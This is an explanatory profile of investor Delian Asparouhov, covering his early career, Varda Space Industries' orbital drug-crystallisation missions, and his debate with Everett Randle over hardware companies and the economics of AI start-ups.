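# Delian Asparouhov: his career at Khosla Ventures, Founders Fund and Varda Space Industries, and how he came to speak about AI

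## From MIT to Khosla Ventures and Founders Fund

Delian Asparouhov is a Bulgarian-born technology investor and a partner at Founders Fund, the venture capital firm Peter Thiel co-founded. He is also co-founder and president of Varda Space Industries, which makes drugs and tests materials in orbit. Investors valued Varda at $1.6 billion in September 2026, according to *Varda Raises $251M Series D* (Feldscher, 2026).

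People who follow AI usually come across Asparouhov through his views on investing or through the Hill and Valley Forum. He argues that AI has made software companies easy to copy, so investors should back companies that build physical things. The forum, which he helped start, is a yearly Washington meeting of lawmakers and technology executives, and through it he has taken a public part in AI policy. He has worked in software, start-ups and investing rather than in AI research.

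A venture capital firm invests other people's money in young companies. Pension funds, universities and rich families, called limited partners, commit money to a fund. The firm uses it to buy shares in start-ups, and the firm and its limited partners share the proceeds if a start-up is later sold or lists on a stock exchange. Most start-ups return little, so a fund depends on a few large successes. *Sean Parker's 'new' role at Founders Fund* (Primack, 2011) reports that Founders Fund closed its fourth fund in 2011 with $625 million in commitments. Start-ups raise money in rounds. A seed round pays for a first product and a few employees. The next round, the Series A, is larger, and investors usually want to see growing revenue before they join.

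Asparouhov has worked as a partner, a principal and a chief of staff. Partners are a firm's senior investors and choose its investments. A principal ranks below them and finds companies, investigates them and argues for them inside the firm. A chief of staff works for one senior person and does whatever that person needs. Asparouhov describes the work of an investor at any rank with a list borrowed from another investor, Sarah Tavel: finding companies, judging them, persuading your own firm, persuading the founder to take your money, and helping the company afterwards. He went through the list with Harry Stebbings in a July 2024 interview on the podcast 20VC (2024). *Twitter's Most Controversial VC Delian Asparouhov* (2024) is a written summary of the interview.

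### MIT, Square and the Thiel Fellowship

Asparouhov gave the fullest account of his early career in early 2021, on The Bioinformatics CRO Podcast's *Episode 12 with Delian Asparouhov*. He grew up doing maths, physics and robotics. Both his parents had PhDs, and he expected to become an academic. He went to MIT to study computer science and planned to enter the space field by joining the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the NASA centre in California that builds many of the agency's robotic spacecraft.

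Start-ups distracted him in his first year. In the summer of 2012 he interned at Square, a payments company, writing Android software, according to *Delian Asparouhov* (NFX investor database). Square's chief operating officer was Keith Rabois, a lawyer by training who had earlier worked at PayPal and LinkedIn (Fortune, 2013). Rabois gave the staff a talk that summer, using a cohort analysis to explain a dip in growth. In a cohort analysis, a company groups customers by when they joined and tracks each group separately, to distinguish a shortage of new customers from a loss of interest among old ones.

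Asparouhov told Stebbings that this talk made him want to stop being an engineer. Summaries of the interview differ on what he wanted to do instead. It was investing according to *Twitter's Most Controversial VC Delian Asparouhov*, and business more broadly according to Recall's *Inside the Walls of Founders Fund* (2024). Business fits better with what he did next, since he spent the following years running a company and became an investor only in 2017. At some point he wrote to Rabois, who answered in five hours. Rabois remembered him as the intern in very short shorts who climbed the air-conditioning ducts, and reasoned that colleagues would only put up with that from a good engineer.

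Back at MIT, he had a roommate who knew a Thiel Fellow. Peter Thiel's programme, the Thiel Fellowship, pays young people to leave or skip university and build something. In 2013 it paid $100,000 over two years and gave fellows access to more than 250 mentors, according to the Thiel Foundation's *Peter Thiel Announces 2013 Class of “20 Under 20” Thiel Fellows* (2013). Fellows had to stop active enrolment for those two years, according to The Daily Princetonian's *Chen '15 wins $100,000 "20 Under 20" Thiel Fellowship* (2013). Asparouhov says he saw the programme mainly as the quickest way back to Silicon Valley. He applied, got in at 19 with a plan to build technology for managing disease, and moved to San Francisco that summer.

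Asparouhov did not graduate from MIT, although some profiles, such as Draftboard's *Delian Asparouhov*, say he did. He says that he dropped out, and Health Data Management's *New EHR Vendor Targets Autism Treatment* described him as a dropout while he was running his first company. The dates also rule out a four-year degree, because the Square internship fell between his first and second years and he had moved to San Francisco a year later. Conference biographies that say he "attended MIT", such as Slush's *Delian Asparouhov*, are accurate but easy to misread as saying he graduated.

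### Nightingale

He first intended his company, Nightingale, to build software for cancer clinics. He told Mashable in a 2014 profile, which EuroChicago reposted, that his family had waited weeks at a time for news while his grandmother was being treated for cancer. The company changed direction after an autism centre in Strongsville, Ohio, asked for help with its workflow. The finished app let therapists record on a tablet how long a child's tantrum lasted or how often he got up from his seat. It also produced reports that staff had previously put together by hand in spreadsheets.

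Eric Bakan, another MIT student, left to join Asparouhov as head of technology, and Asparouhov split his monthly Thiel money with him. The two went through the summer 2014 batch of Y Combinator, a programme that gives start-ups a little money and a few months of coaching in return for shares. Y Combinator's *Nightingale* page now lists the company as inactive. Health Data Management reported that Nightingale had five employees, ten clients and $660,000 in seed money when its product came out of testing. The product cost $15 per user per month, with bulk discounts and separate terms for schools. At full price, the company would have needed about 5,500 paying therapists to take in $1 million a year, a large number for five employees to sign up.

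Asparouhov said in 2021 that Nightingale went "okay, not amazing". It reached ramen profitability, meaning that revenue covered the founders' costs if they lived very cheaply, but it did not earn enough to raise a Series A. He gave no specific reason, saying only that he had banged his head against a wall trying to make the company work. He said it taught him to raise money, sell, hire and fire. He says he spent three and a half to four years on it, slightly longer than the 2013 to 2016 that NFX gives.

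### Whom the Fellowship helps and whom it harms

On The Bioinformatics CRO Podcast, Asparouhov praised the Fellowship's record but said that most people should stay in college. He said people mocked the programme when he was in it, but fellows had since started Ethereum, Figma and Upstart, and he could think of almost no other programme with as high a proportion of large successes. He thinks someone who isn't ready will waste the time and the $100,000 and end up worse off than if they had stayed in college.

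He was confident that this had happened to some fellows he knew. His example was a student who could have graduated as valedictorian at Dartmouth, taken a good job in investment banking and moved to start-ups three or four years later. Taken off that track, such a person lost any sense of what he wanted to do. Nobody at the Fellowship would tell fellows what success meant, so the ones who did well were those who could set their own goals and keep going without anyone's approval. He thinks most people are not like that, and he credits college with providing structure and a social life that many 19-year-olds need.

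Asparouhov says the Fellowship's successes come from picking unusual people and from teaching them early to take large risks. His examples can't show how much each contributed. If selection mattered most, many of the same people would have built something anyway, and leaving university added little. Testing this would mean comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed out, whereas he was speaking from memory about people he knew. The same limit applies to the harm he describes, though there at least he was criticising a programme that had helped him.

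His own case is mixed too. The Fellowship got him to San Francisco and paid for the start of Nightingale. But he had first come across Rabois, who gave him his career in investing, during a summer job while still enrolled.

### Teespring and the offer from Rabois

After Nightingale, he spent about a year at Teespring, a website where people design and sell printed T-shirts. He says he was VP of Growth, and 20VC gives the similar title "Head of Growth", but NFX lists him as general manager first of the marketplace and then of music and entertainment. He may have held all of these posts within a year, but his own description is safer because it matches the biographies he has used as a speaker.

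He called Teespring a kind of "spring break" and thought it had filled a gap in his education. He had now seen how a company with 350 people and $300 million a year ran, and what an executive there did all day. Friends of his who had been founders since they were 19 or 20 had never worked inside a large company.

He then wanted to start another company, but none of his ideas or possible teams worked out in time. Rabois, who had moved to Khosla Ventures in 2013, offered to make him his chief of staff. The firm's founder, Vinod Khosla, belongs to the generation of Silicon Valley investors who had built companies themselves, having co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Wellfound's *Nightingale App Funding Information* lists Rabois among Nightingale's 13 investors, so he had probably invested in Asparouhov years before hiring him.

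### What he learned at Khosla Ventures

NFX lists Asparouhov as chief of staff from 2017 to 2018 and then as a principal until 2019, which matches his own memory of about two years at the firm. He learned mostly by sitting near Rabois for 12 hours a day, which he calls osmosis. He wrote essays on what he picked up and discussed them on Village Global's *Delian Asparouhov’s Lessons From Keith Rabois* (2020).

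Rabois's most lasting lesson for Asparouhov was about how to start a company. A common approach in Silicon Valley is to release something small, see what customers do with it and adjust. Rabois preferred to work like a film studio, which starts with a script. The founder plans the company first, then recruits a co-founder for each of the main risks, then raises the money and builds it. Asparouhov later put Varda together this way. A founder with a bad plan, however, may not find out until after spending a great deal. Asparouhov replies that customer feedback is fine for small improvements but would never have produced Tesla or the iPhone. That may be true, but both of those succeeded, so they are little evidence of how many founders with an equally firm vision went broke.

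Rabois also taught him to look for what he calls a spark, a narrow field where a founder is better than 99 people in 100. The sign could be a gold medal in the international programming olympiad or an early obsession with freight. The investor then has to judge whether that talent is useful to the company.

Asparouhov concluded that a junior investor gets ahead by doing what senior ones can't or won't. Within a week of learning about Sword Health, a Portuguese health company, through a cold email, he was on an overnight flight to Portugal. He read the company's scientific papers and worked through a list of a hundred questions that Khosla wanted answered. He started with the last of the five parts of the job on Tavel's list, helping companies that Rabois had already backed. Their founders then vouched for him to others.

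Unlike Rabois, Asparouhov was interested in space. He had followed SpaceX as a hobby, and around 2017 he realised it could be part of his job. He began going to space conferences and meeting the heads of venture-backed space start-ups. When people asked what he would ever leave investing for, he said a space company. He changed his mind about having to leave after watching colleagues start companies while working as investors. Rabois had helped start Opendoor, which buys and sells homes, and Trae Stephens at Founders Fund had helped start the defence company Anduril. Investors call this incubation, in which someone at a venture firm finds the idea, the founders and the first money for a company while keeping his job.

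### Founders Fund

Rabois left Khosla Ventures for Founders Fund in February 2019 (Malik, 2019). Asparouhov joined at about the same time. O'Shea (2025), in *LIVE FROM VARDA*, marked his sixth anniversary at Founders Fund in March 2025. The timing suggests that Rabois brought him along, and the two kept working together.

He joined as a principal. Late in 2019 he wanted the firm to put more money into Sword Health, at a valuation of $100 million. He took the idea straight to Thiel and failed to get it approved. In 2024 he estimated that the $10 million he had wanted to invest would have grown to about $300 million. It was one of his first lessons at the firm, and he now takes a proposal first to the colleagues most likely to attack it, then goes to Thiel once two or three of them are convinced.

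Founders Fund holds formal votes, with rules that vary by cheque size, but Asparouhov puts more weight on the firm's small size, which was about 12 investors in 2024. Nobody earns a personal share of the credit for a particular deal, so investors have little reason to keep a good company to themselves. He expects this to stop working above 20 people, because the number of relationships grows much faster than the headcount, from 66 pairs among 12 people to 190 among 20. Stephens and Brian Singerman, another senior investor there, held that great founders need no help, but Asparouhov sits on boards and checks in every month, much as Rabois had taught him to.

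The firm made him a partner in 2023. Margaux MacColl, who profiled him for The Information in the days before Varda's first launch that year, described him as newly promoted, 29 years old and a protégé of Thiel. The description is fair, since he had received Thiel's money at 19 and now worked at Thiel's firm, but it leaves out Rabois, who had trained him day to day. Rabois returned to Khosla Ventures in January 2024, as reported in The Information's *Founders Fund’s Keith Rabois to Return to Khosla Ventures*. Asparouhov stayed, and Founders Fund's *Delian Asparouhov* still lists him as a partner and as president of Varda.

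## Varda Space Industries, Will Bruey and El Segundo

Varda launches small uncrewed capsules, processes materials inside them in orbit and brings them back to Earth. Asparouhov told The Bioinformatics CRO Podcast in early 2021 that he had been thinking about such a company since about 2010. He compared space to California, which he said grew because of the gold rush, not because the government paid for Lewis and Clark's expedition. He argued that if people could make money in orbit, regular traffic would follow, and eventually mining on asteroids and the Moon. Almost nobody in space is buying anything yet, so the first products would have to be for customers on Earth.

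### Why crystals grow differently in orbit

Most pills contain their drug as a crystal. Molecules of the same drug can often pack into different crystal forms, called polymorphs, and some dissolve more easily than others, which affects how much of the drug a patient absorbs. In the best-known case, Abbott had to withdraw capsules of its HIV medicine ritonavir in 1998 because a less soluble polymorph had started to appear in production.

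A crystal grows when molecules dissolved in a liquid attach themselves to a tiny starting crystal. Gravity disturbs this growth. Crystals are usually denser than the liquid, so they sink and pile up (sedimentation). Differences in temperature and concentration also make some of the liquid less dense. This liquid rises and creates currents (convection) that carry molecules to some parts of a crystal faster than to others. A spacecraft in orbit is constantly falling around the Earth along with everything inside it, so both effects nearly disappear. Molecules then reach the crystal mostly by slow random drift. The crystals can be more uniform in size, and sometimes have a form that is hard to produce on Earth.

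There is good evidence that this can matter for a real medicine. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Varda tests cancer-drug crystallisation in space* (2026) describes a 2019 study in which the drug company Merck and its collaborators grew crystals of Keytruda, a cancer antibody, on the International Space Station. The crystals were more uniform than those grown on the ground, and the liquid containing them was less viscous, which is useful for an injection.

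On the podcast, Asparouhov went further. He traced the effect to Gibbs free energy, which determines which arrangement of molecules is most stable, and said a factory in space could produce 100% of the polymorph it wanted. But gravity has almost no effect on which polymorph is most stable. It affects how molecules arrive at the crystal, and so which polymorph appears first and how evenly it grows. A company has to test each drug to find out whether crystallizing it in space improves it.

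### What a flight has to earn

Asparouhov's test for a product compares the value added by making it in orbit, per kilogram, with the cost of sending that kilogram up. The spacecraft and the trip home cost money too, so the full version is:

extra value per kilogram > (launch + spacecraft + return) ÷ kilograms of product brought back

The round numbers in this example are invented. A flight costs $10 million in all and brings back 10 kg of product, so processing it in orbit must add more than $1 million per kilogram to its value for the flight to make a profit. Optical fibre worth an extra $100,000 per kilogram would bring in only $1 million, and the flight would lose $9 million. Ten kilograms of a drug taken in 10-milligram doses is a million doses, so the flight adds $10 to the cost of each, which a drugmaker might easily recover on an expensive cancer treatment.

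The test also explains why he started when he did. SpaceX flew a new rocket booster in May 2020 and reused it several times before the year ended, faster than he had expected. He bet that launch prices would keep falling while Varda developed its first products. He expected cheaper materials to pass the test later, and thought even Apple's computer chips might one day.

Varda now has a way to reduce the flight cost per dose. Its chief strategy officer, Michael Reilly, says in *New mission will test making cancer drugs in space* (Fitzpatrick, 2026) that the company can make "seed quantities" in orbit and propagate them on Earth. A seed is a small crystal that makes dissolved molecules crystallize in the same form. If 1 kg of seeds from the hypothetical flight above were used to produce 1,000 kg of the drug on the ground, the flight would add only 10 cents to each dose.

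Seeding could also give Varda less reason to fly. If crystals grown on Earth from space-made seeds can serve as seeds themselves, a drugmaker may need only one successful flight. Merck's researchers used what they learned in orbit to produce uniform crystals on the ground by controlling mixing and temperature. In 2021 Asparouhov imagined payloads filling a whole Falcon 9 rocket every week. A seed business could be very profitable, for instance through a share of drug sales, and still create little of the traffic he founded Varda to create.

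### Starting the company with Bruey

Asparouhov says the pandemic gave him the free time to plan Varda in 2020. The company raised its first $9 million that December, and its official founding date is January 2021. He had the idea and knew investors, but he had never built a spacecraft.

Will Bruey joined SpaceX in 2012, worked on the Falcon 9 rocket and became a lead engineer for the electronics of Dragon, the capsule that carries cargo to the space station and back. He also worked in mission control on eight flights to the station. After leaving in 2018, he ran technology for a trading business at Merrill Lynch, then co-founded Also Capital, a venture fund for hardware companies. He met Asparouhov in 2019. Some accounts name Daniel Marshall as a third co-founder of Varda, while others list only Bruey and Asparouhov.

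Choosing Bruey as chief executive fits Rabois's method of recruiting a co-founder for each main risk. Varda's largest technical risk was that its capsule would not survive reentry, and few engineers outside government had worked on one that had. Bruey had also been an investor, so he could judge the business as well as the engineering.

Bruey runs the company. He set out its flight schedule, hiring and drug plans in an interview with Gorman (2026), *Varda’s Prescription for Growth, From CEO Will Bruey*. Asparouhov is president and has kept his job at Founders Fund throughout. His clearest contributions are the original plan, the early money and recruiting Bruey, and he has often spoken for Varda in public. Bruey and the staff deserve most of the credit for the engineering.

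After the first $9 million, Varda raised $42 million in July 2021, $90 million in April 2024 and $187 million in July 2025. A $251 million round in September 2026 brought the total to nearly $600 million. Lux Capital and Natural Capital led that round, and Feldscher lists Founders Fund, Khosla Ventures and Also Capital among the other investors. Both founders have ties to firms that own part of Varda. Those firms have a reason to think well of the company, so the decision by other investors to lead the latest round is better evidence of its value.

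### From telecoms materials to drugs

Varda has ended up in a business that Asparouhov said he wanted to avoid. In early 2021 he expected its first customers to be telecoms companies and the military, buying small amounts of very expensive material. He called it a "Foxconn for space", after the company that assembles iPhones for Apple, because Varda would handle the physics and transport for products that other companies owned. He said he did not want to make cancer drugs or seek approvals from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Ideally, a company like Pfizer would send one step of its manufacturing through orbit.

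He did warn that Varda would have to develop its own products first, since nobody would rely on an untested factory. But by the first launch in 2023 the cargo was a drug, and the company has since expanded its pharmaceutical work. Its W-7 mission in late 2026 carried Varda's own experiment on PROTACs, large molecules that bring a harmful protein to the cell's disposal machinery. Some could treat cancer, but they often crystallise badly and dissolve poorly. Varda is also working to qualify its spacecraft under good manufacturing practice, the quality rules for making medicines. According to Gorman, it expects to be ready for animal studies in 2028 or 2029.

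His cost test may explain why Varda chose drugs, since few other products are worth so much per kilogram. But drugs are slow to reach the market, because human trials come after animal studies and usually take years themselves. Company officials talk of moving towards the market in the next few years, which looks optimistic unless Varda starts with a new form of a drug that regulators have already approved. Bruey says Varda itself is "holding up the show", not the FDA, which deals with new manufacturing technologies all the time.

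An agreement with United Therapeutics, announced in May 2026, is closer to what Asparouhov first had in mind. United Therapeutics, which develops treatments for rare lung diseases, provides the drug expertise, and Varda provides the processing and the flights. Reilly expects the first mission in 2027.

### W-1 and the fight over landing

Varda launched its first spacecraft, W-1, in June 2023. It weighed about 300 kg and carried equipment for growing ritonavir crystals. A satellite bus bought from Rocket Lab supplied its power, steering and communications. Varda planned to land W-1's capsule that August at the Utah Test and Training Range, a military site, but did not yet have a re-entry licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA had allowed the launch on the understanding that Varda and the range would settle the matter with the agency before the capsule was due back.

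On 6 September the FAA refused permission for the re-entry, saying Varda had not shown that it met the regulations, which limit expected public casualties to one per 10,000 re-entries. The Air Force also refused the use of its range at that point, citing its safety and risk analysis. Varda asked the FAA to reconsider and began looking at a landing site in Australia. Asparouhov blamed poor coordination among three organisations that had never done this together.

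Both accounts are plausible. Nobody had yet obtained a re-entry licence under the FAA's new Part 450 rules, and the agency could not finish its work without a confirmed landing site for the capsule. But Varda was partly responsible for coordination and had chosen to launch before it was finished. The FAA therefore had to decide about a capsule that was already in orbit and would eventually come down with or without permission. In April 2024 the FAA said it would no longer let companies launch a re-entry vehicle before they had permission to return it.

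The FAA granted the licence on 14 February 2024, and W-1 landed in Utah a week later, after more than eight months in orbit. Varda and its collaborators reported recovering ritonavir in Form III, a crystal structure that can persist even though another is more stable, and said that vibration, heat, radiation and deceleration had not spoiled it. This was a success for the transport, because a drug that changed form on the way down would be useless. It was weaker evidence for manufacturing in space, since chemists had already made Form III on Earth.

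Varda later became the first company to get a Part 450 licence covering many re-entries. The licence, issued for W-4, runs through 2029 and lets Varda bring back capsules of the same series without resubmitting the safety documents each time. That removes much of the delay that held up W-1, though landings in Australia also need Australian approval.

### The flights since

By early December 2026 Varda had launched nine spacecraft and recovered eight capsules.

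| Mission | Launched | Outcome | Main cargo or purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| W-1 | June 2023 | Landed in Utah, February 2024 | Ritonavir crystals |
| W-2 | January 2025 | Landed in Australia, February 2025 | Air Force and NASA experiments |
| W-3 | March 2025 | Landed in Australia, May 2025 | Air Force navigation system |
| W-4 | June 2025 | Burned up, May 2026 | First spacecraft with Varda's own bus |
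| W-5 | November 2025 | Landed in Australia, January 2026 | US Navy payload |
| W-6 | March 2026 | Landed in Australia, May 2026 | Heat-shield tests for NASA and other agencies |
| W-7 | October 2026 | Landed in Australia, December 2026 | PROTAC crystals |
| W-8 | October 2026 | Landed in Australia, November 2026 | Heat-shield materials and sensors for a US military study |
| W-9 | October 2026 | Landed in Australia, November 2026 | Military navigation test |

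All of Varda's Australian landings were at the Koonibba Test Range, a remote site in South Australia run by Southern Launch. W-1 landed in Utah and W-4 never landed, so some summaries are wrong to say that all of Varda's capsules came down at Koonibba. SASIC's *touch down fourth capsule lands at koonibba test range* confirms the count, because W-6 would have been the fifth capsule there if W-4 had also landed at the site.

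The loss of W-4 was important because it was the first flight of a bus Varda had designed itself, and it carried the first heat shield material Varda had made itself, under licence from NASA. In September 2025 Southern Launch still expected W-4 back by the end of the year, according to ASDNews' *Southern Launch and Varda Space Industries Sign Contract* (2025). It stayed in orbit until 22 May 2026, when it burned up in the atmosphere. The bus is a plausible cause, since Varda changed the design for W-5 using lessons from W-4, but that doesn't prove the bus was at fault.

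W-5 therefore achieved what W-4 was supposed to. Exterra JSC's *W-5 Mission Reentry Brings Varda Spacecraft Back to Earth* (2026) calls it the first full mission on Varda's own bus, and NASA (2026) calls it the first return of a capsule protected entirely by Varda's heat shield material. Neither mentions that W-4 had been meant to do this first. Feldscher's count of six re-entry missions flown by September 2026 includes W-4, although only five capsules had come back by then.

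W-7 came back safely. Gorman reported on 4 December that Varda expected it to land that day, and two days later SatNews' *Southern Launch and Varda Space Industries Return W-7 Capsule to South Australia* (2026) reported its return. It was the third capsule to return in about a month. Bruey argued that crystallising commercial drugs while flying this often showed the business was "going to take off". The flight rate is good evidence that Varda can run the transport, but little evidence that the PROTAC crystals are any better. Varda had not yet examined the results when Bruey spoke.

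Government testing was the main purpose of six of the eight recovered capsules. A returning capsule enters the atmosphere at about 8 km per second, and laboratories struggle to reproduce the resulting heat and stress for long. These conditions endanger most customers' cargo, but they are the reason to fly for anyone testing a heat shield or navigation system. The Air Force Research Laboratory funded the W-3 flight (Albon, 2025, *Varda lands third space capsule, carrying key hypersonic flight data*). Asparouhov was right in 2021 that the military would be an early customer, but it is mostly paying for reentry, not for materials made in orbit. These flights give Varda practice and income while its drug work continues.

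Varda plans at least six re-entries in 2027, half for customers and half for its own research, and Bruey expects one a month in 2028. It has a contract for 20 more landings at Koonibba. It will also have a powerful competitor in SpaceX, which launches its spacecraft. SpaceX first flew a new return capsule called Starfall in June 2026 (Wall, 2026, *What is Starfall?*), and Fitzpatrick reports that SpaceX designed it partly for manufacturing in space. Varda has several years' head start in handling drugs, but SpaceX controls the rocket and can launch its own capsule at cost.

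### El Segundo

Varda began in Torrance, south of Los Angeles, and is now based a few miles away in El Segundo, a small city beside Los Angeles International Airport. Asparouhov has said that the company stayed near Los Angeles because the people it wanted to recruit were there. Boeing, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon have large operations in El Segundo, and the US Space Force manages much of its satellite buying from a base in the city. SpaceX started there in 2002 before moving to nearby Hawthorne. Start-ups in the area can hire engineers from these employers who have already built and flown spacecraft, without requiring them to move house. Bruey himself brought experience from SpaceX to Varda.

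From about 2023, a younger group of companies made El Segundo fashionable among technology investors, who began calling it "the Gundo". They include Rainmaker, which seeds clouds to produce rain, Valar Atomics, which is developing nuclear reactors, and Neros, which makes military drones. Reporters who visited found mostly young men, enormous American flags and much talk about rebuilding the country. Critics think some of this is image-making by companies that have produced little so far, and others object to how much of the work is for weapons. The first complaint is hard to make about Varda, which has built spacecraft, but the second applies in part because heat shields and hypersonic navigation are useful for missiles as well as capsules.

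When Varda was founded, the aerospace industry had been in the area for decades and SpaceX had been training engineers there for 18 years, so neither Asparouhov nor Bruey started this scene. Varda added jobs, with about 140 employees in 2025, and became an example of a venture-backed company that could bring a spacecraft home. Asparouhov also invested in local businesses, including Hadrian, which makes parts for aerospace companies. In March 2026 Varda took over a former Mattel toy plant in El Segundo, according to a Los Angeles Times headline on Varda's press page.

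## His case for hardware companies and his view of AI start-ups

Asparouhov prefers hard tech, investors' term for companies whose main difficulty is engineering physical things. He gave his fullest defence of it in a debate with Everett Randle on 15 August 2025 on TBPN, a daily live show about technology and business. Randle, a partner at the venture firm Kleiner Perkins, had worked with Asparouhov at Founders Fund and teased him there for liking companies that sell things for less than they cost to make. Asparouhov agreed the description was fair.

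### Gross margin, EBITDA margin and monopoly

Investors often judge a young company by its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells. Software companies do well on this measure because serving one more customer costs them very little. Asparouhov thinks the figure is misleading, especially early on, because it leaves out the cost of salespeople and advertising. He cares about the EBITDA margin a company will have once it is mature. This is the share of revenue left after running costs like these, but before interest, tax, depreciation (the yearly loss in value of buildings and machines) and amortisation.

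He thinks a company's margin depends mostly on how close it comes to a monopoly. A company with no serious rivals can charge more and spend less on winning customers. He argued that subscription software companies rarely come close to a monopoly, even when they look dominant. His example was Salesforce, which by his figures has about 25% of the market for customer-management software and an EBITDA margin of about 40%. The example is odd because most manufacturers have lower margins than that.

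He thought hard engineering kept rivals out. He compared Varda with Captions, a company Randle had backed, whose app uses AI to caption social media videos. He thought two Stanford graduates with $100 million could probably copy Captions, because good voice recognition models already exist and the graduates could buy advertising on TikTok. Even with $200 million, he thought, they would struggle to build satellites, re-entry capsules and bioreactors that work in space. His argument is convincing about two graduates, but less so about an established company such as SpaceX, which flew a rival capsule ten months later.

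Here is an example with invented figures, in millions of dollars a year:

| | Software company | Hardware company, early | Hardware company, mature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Direct costs | 20 | 15 | 55 |
| **Gross margin** | **80%** | **−50%** | **45%** |
| Sales and marketing | 45 | 1 | 3 |
| Other running costs | 20 | 9 | 12 |
| EBITDA | 15 | −15 | 30 |
| **EBITDA margin** | **15%** | **−150%** | **30%** |

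An investor who looked only at early gross margin would reject the hardware company, which ends up with twice the EBITDA margin of the software company. But the example assumes that the hardware company survives and that its production costs fall a long way, and many hardware companies run out of money before that happens.

### Randle's test

Randle judged companies by their return on invested capital, which is a year's operating profit divided by the money put into the business. In his view, a great company earns more on its capital than the market does, can invest a lot of capital at that rate, and keeps this up for a long time. He said that physical businesses can meet this standard and gave Costco as an example.

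He argued that digital products pass more easily because they gain lasting advantages sooner. One is the network effect, where a product becomes more useful as more people use it. More drivers on Uber mean shorter waits, which attract more riders, who attract more drivers. Digital products can also reach millions of new customers without a new factory, and he cited the fast growth of OpenAI and Anthropic.

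His test changes the result of the example above, because EBITDA ignores the cost of machines wearing out. Suppose the mature hardware company has spent $250 million building its factory and covering early losses, and its machines lose $15 million in value each year. Its operating profit is then $15 million, a return of 6%. If the software company has spent $50 million and owns almost no machines, it earns about the same profit, but its return is 30%. The hardware company would need an operating profit of $75 million a year to match that. A monopoly might let it raise prices enough, but building more factories like the first would leave the return at 6%.

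Asparouhov could reply that Randle's test also depends on how long the profits last. If rivals copy the software after three years, it will have earned back only $45 million of its $50 million. But the hardware company needs almost 17 years to pay back its $250 million, so its protection from rivals has to last much longer. The disagreement is therefore about how long each kind of product keeps rivals away and whether the extra years are worth the extra capital, which will differ from company to company.

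Asparouhov and Randle both cited Uber and DoorDash to support their arguments. Asparouhov sees them as largely physical businesses that cautious investors rejected because of early losses, while Randle sees them as digital marketplaces with network effects. The two companies are good evidence that early losses can be worth bearing, but they offer little evidence about factories, because drivers and couriers mostly supply their own vehicles.

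Nvidia, which designs the chips most AI companies use, was Asparouhov's best example of a monopoly in hardware. According to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), it made a net profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, or 56 cents on each dollar. But its gross margin was 74.8%, about what a software company might have, and it pays other companies to manufacture its chips. Asparouhov himself said some of Nvidia's strength comes from CUDA, its software for programming the chips. Nvidia supports his view of monopoly, but it would also pass Randle's test.

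### Hadrian, Rippling and his other deals

Asparouhov and Randle had each backed a company that did well, but by different routes. In 2021 Asparouhov was enthusiastic about Hadrian, which makes aerospace parts, and Randle about Rippling, which sells payroll and staff management software. Asparouhov said that Rippling had a high gross margin from the start but still has to spend heavily to find customers. Hadrian began with a deeply negative gross margin, but now that it has grown, it spends very little on sales because only 10 or 15 customers matter and they give it more work once it delivers.

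Hadrian fits his argument well, but having so few customers is also a risk, because each can bargain hard and losing one would hurt. Two successes that the investors picked themselves also can't show which kind of company fails more often.

His other deals don't all fit his case for hardware. *Twitter's Most Controversial VC Delian Asparouhov* credits him with leading Founders Fund's deals in Ramp, which provides company cards and software for controlling spending, and in Sword Health. He had a long involvement with Sword, which is consistent with that credit, although Founders Fund turned down the investment he proposed in late 2019. It is less certain that he led the Ramp deal, because Keith Rabois is also described as having led it while at Founders Fund. The firm led a $49 million round for EnduroSat, a Bulgarian satellite maker, in May 2025, but that doesn't establish that Asparouhov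 led the deal himself.

Ramp is mostly a software and finance business, so he does not insist on hardware. His reply to one of the hosts helps explain why. Asked whether investors have a moral duty to back work such as rebuilding American industry, Asparouhov said his first job is to earn returns for the limited partners, and that he tries not to moralise when choosing investments. He does bring moral aims to policy work in Washington, and he acknowledged that these can end up affecting investment returns.

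Returns also depend on the price an investor pays, and hard tech had become expensive. Asparouhov said he had recently seen investors value a hardware company at 100 times its revenue, and that even some investors in his own portfolio companies did not understand how many years it would take for gross margin to turn positive. The day before the debate, also on TBPN, he said that start-ups in AI or in aerospace and defence could raise money in about a week at extreme prices, while investors had almost no interest in anything else. In January 2026, he again said on TBPN that venture money was concentrating in a few large companies. His case for hardware was therefore stronger for someone buying into Hadrian in 2021 than for someone paying 100 times revenue in 2025.

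### Which AI companies keep the money

Asparouhov divides AI businesses into two groups. Foundation-model companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train large general models. Application companies sell products built on AI models, often rented from others. He calls many application companies "AI slop" companies. He objects that they may show impressive early revenue but have little to stop a rival from renting the same model and selling the same thing. Losses alone can't be his complaint, since he defends them in hardware.

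Randle accepted part of this. In the 2010s, he said, a software company typically faced two or three competitors, and serving another customer cost it almost nothing. AI companies face many more competitors, with perhaps ten times as much capital. They also pay for inference, the computing needed each time a model answers. Inference is sold by the token, a small chunk of text. Randle thought the price of the best models was falling more slowly than before, while the price of older capabilities was still collapsing.

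Randle therefore thought an application company's prospects depended on whether customers would pay more than the tokens cost and on how much of its work needed the best models. He thought nobody yet knew whether Cursor, a popular coding tool, could charge that much. He was more hopeful about products that do work a company would otherwise pay staff to do. Some customers were reportedly spending about a tenth of a developer's full cost on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, far more than most software earns per user.

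Asparouhov replied that if cheap models were good enough for most purposes, application companies should be growing fastest, since they can switch to whichever model is cheapest. But foundation-model companies had grown fastest for the previous 18 months. He thought this was because the customers who pay most want the most capable model. Randle answered that ChatGPT, which brought in the largest share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue, is itself an application. He thought its brand was so strong that OpenAI could put a rival's model behind it and the average user would not notice.

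Randle is right that ChatGPT is an application, but its success is weak support for investing in companies like Captions. OpenAI owns both the product and the model, so it doesn't have to buy the model from a supplier that also competes with it. Randle's two conditions are a better guide to whether a company that rents its models can keep a good margin.

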